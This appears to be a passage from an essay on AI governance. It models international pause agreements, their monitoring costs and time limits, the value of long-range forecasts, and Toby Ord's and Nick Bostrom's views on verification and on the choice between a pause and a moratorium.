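All the other figures are calculated from two inputs, the 75 and the 40 percent. What researchers do during the pause matters about as much as its length. A six-month pause with the extra computing power lowers the risk slightly more than a 12-month pause without it.

A country that paused alone for 24 months would exceed the 12-month limit, and its rival would probably overtake it. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 24-month pause by both leading countries left a 6.7 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan also asks how long such an agreement could last.

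Under an agreement to pause AI development, each country must be able to detect secret development by the other and respond before the other gains a decisive lead. At the start of the pause, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after 24 months the rival would need only 5.74 months. A shorter time to respond requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

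In Gan's example this happens when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which gives a threshold for the length of the pause.

| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which both countries gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

A 24-month pause therefore fails under the basic terms but holds with either improvement. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, and those 60 months far exceed all three limits. If monitoring cost twice as much as assumed, no agreement would hold even at the start.

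The dates are less certain than their decimal places make them look, because they depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. They also assume that the rival has much less computing power than the leader. A rival with equal computing power that was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Even where an agreement is possible, both countries could still race in the model because each expects the other to.

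### When long-range forecasts lose their value

People who can revise a plan every year may not need to know much about the distant future. In *Valuing predictability*, Millner and Heyen (2017) study someone who receives new forecasts in every period and can adjust each time, at a cost that rises disproportionately with the size of the adjustment. Their example is the head of a disaster relief organisation who hears on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the coast on Friday. She can send some supplies immediately and move them on Tuesday, when a better forecast comes out.

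The value of an early forecast depends on how much it costs to change course late. Suppose that moving staff between projects costs a safety organisation the square of the number moved that year. Moving ten people in one year costs 100, but moving five a year for two years costs 50. An extra year's warning is therefore worth at most 50. It is worth less if the warning might be wrong, and nothing if moving people is free.

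Millner and Heyen find that when decisions are easy to adjust, or people care much less about later years, accuracy is most valuable for the nearest period and steadily less valuable for later ones. When decisions are hard to adjust and people are patient, the most valuable forecast is for a later period, though often still only one or two periods ahead. Over the past 45 years, hurricane forecast errors have fallen most at long range, but for many users, most of the gain in value still comes from the smaller improvements at short and medium range.

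A funder who reviews grants every year has good reason to pay little attention to whether AI will arrive in 2038 or 2045, because by 2035 the funder will have better forecasts and can still change the budget. A forecast of the next two years is more useful because it affects how the funder uses the money it is about to spend.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. In the model, the best action in one period is independent of the best action in the next, so a forecast for next year contains no information about later years. News about AI usually changes the best action in both periods, so a good short-range forecast may be even more useful than in the model. A larger difference is that people in the model can reverse any decision if they spend enough, but no amount of spending can bring a superintelligence back under control once it has escaped.

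### Actions that can't be undone or take years to prepare

When preparation takes years, people can't wait for a clear warning and then adjust. A government might be deciding whether to adopt the pause in the donor's example, which removes 30 percent of the risk of a 100-unit loss and costs 2 units. The threshold for pausing is a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The government thinks the chance is 5 percent, so pausing now would lose 0.5 units on average.

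Suppose that in three years the evidence will show a probability of either 2 percent (a three in four chance) or 14 percent (a one in four chance). A pause is worth 2.2 units at 14 percent, so being able to pause then is worth a quarter of that today, or 0.55 units, if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If inspectors and a treaty take three years to arrange, this government should spend up to 0.55 units on them now, even though it shouldn't pause now and probably never will. Barnett and Scher's proposal to build the means to halt AI development can therefore make sense even to someone who rejects an immediate halt.

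The decision here depends on the forecast for three years ahead, which frequent updates can't replace. If a government starts preparing for a pause only when the estimate reaches 14 percent, the pause will come three years late.

In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Toby Ord gave a reason to start early on verification, which he sees as the main obstacle to an agreement between the US and China. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them, to prove that the bombers had been destroyed. Ord thinks people reach ideas like that only after working on the problem for a long time, and that many who now call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests that the US and China might destroy matching numbers of chips. Nobody knows whether years of work would produce a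 good enough method, but a government that waits for the crisis won't have time to do that work.

Ord also distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes by default, from a moratorium, which lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers a moratorium because nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. Bostrom, by contrast, fears that a brief pause could turn into a permanent ban. Like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water, people may put off the launch a little longer each time the date arrives.

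The default matters most if people can't agree on whether to proceed, because a pause then ends in a launch, while a moratorium may never end. If deadlock is equally likely under both, the choice depends on the highest risk at which building advanced AI is still better than never building it. Someone who accepts Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent should want development to resume by default, while someone who accepts Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent should want a moratorium unless the risk has become tiny.

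Deadlock may not be equally likely, though. Ord thinks a long moratorium could become normal, discourage investment in the banned systems and get easier to maintain. He also accepts that it could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the permitted limit with growing stocks of chips. If the moratorium collapsed in that situation, the race could resume faster than before. Ord suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. This would slow the build-up of chips, but it would need to start years before anyone lifted the ban.
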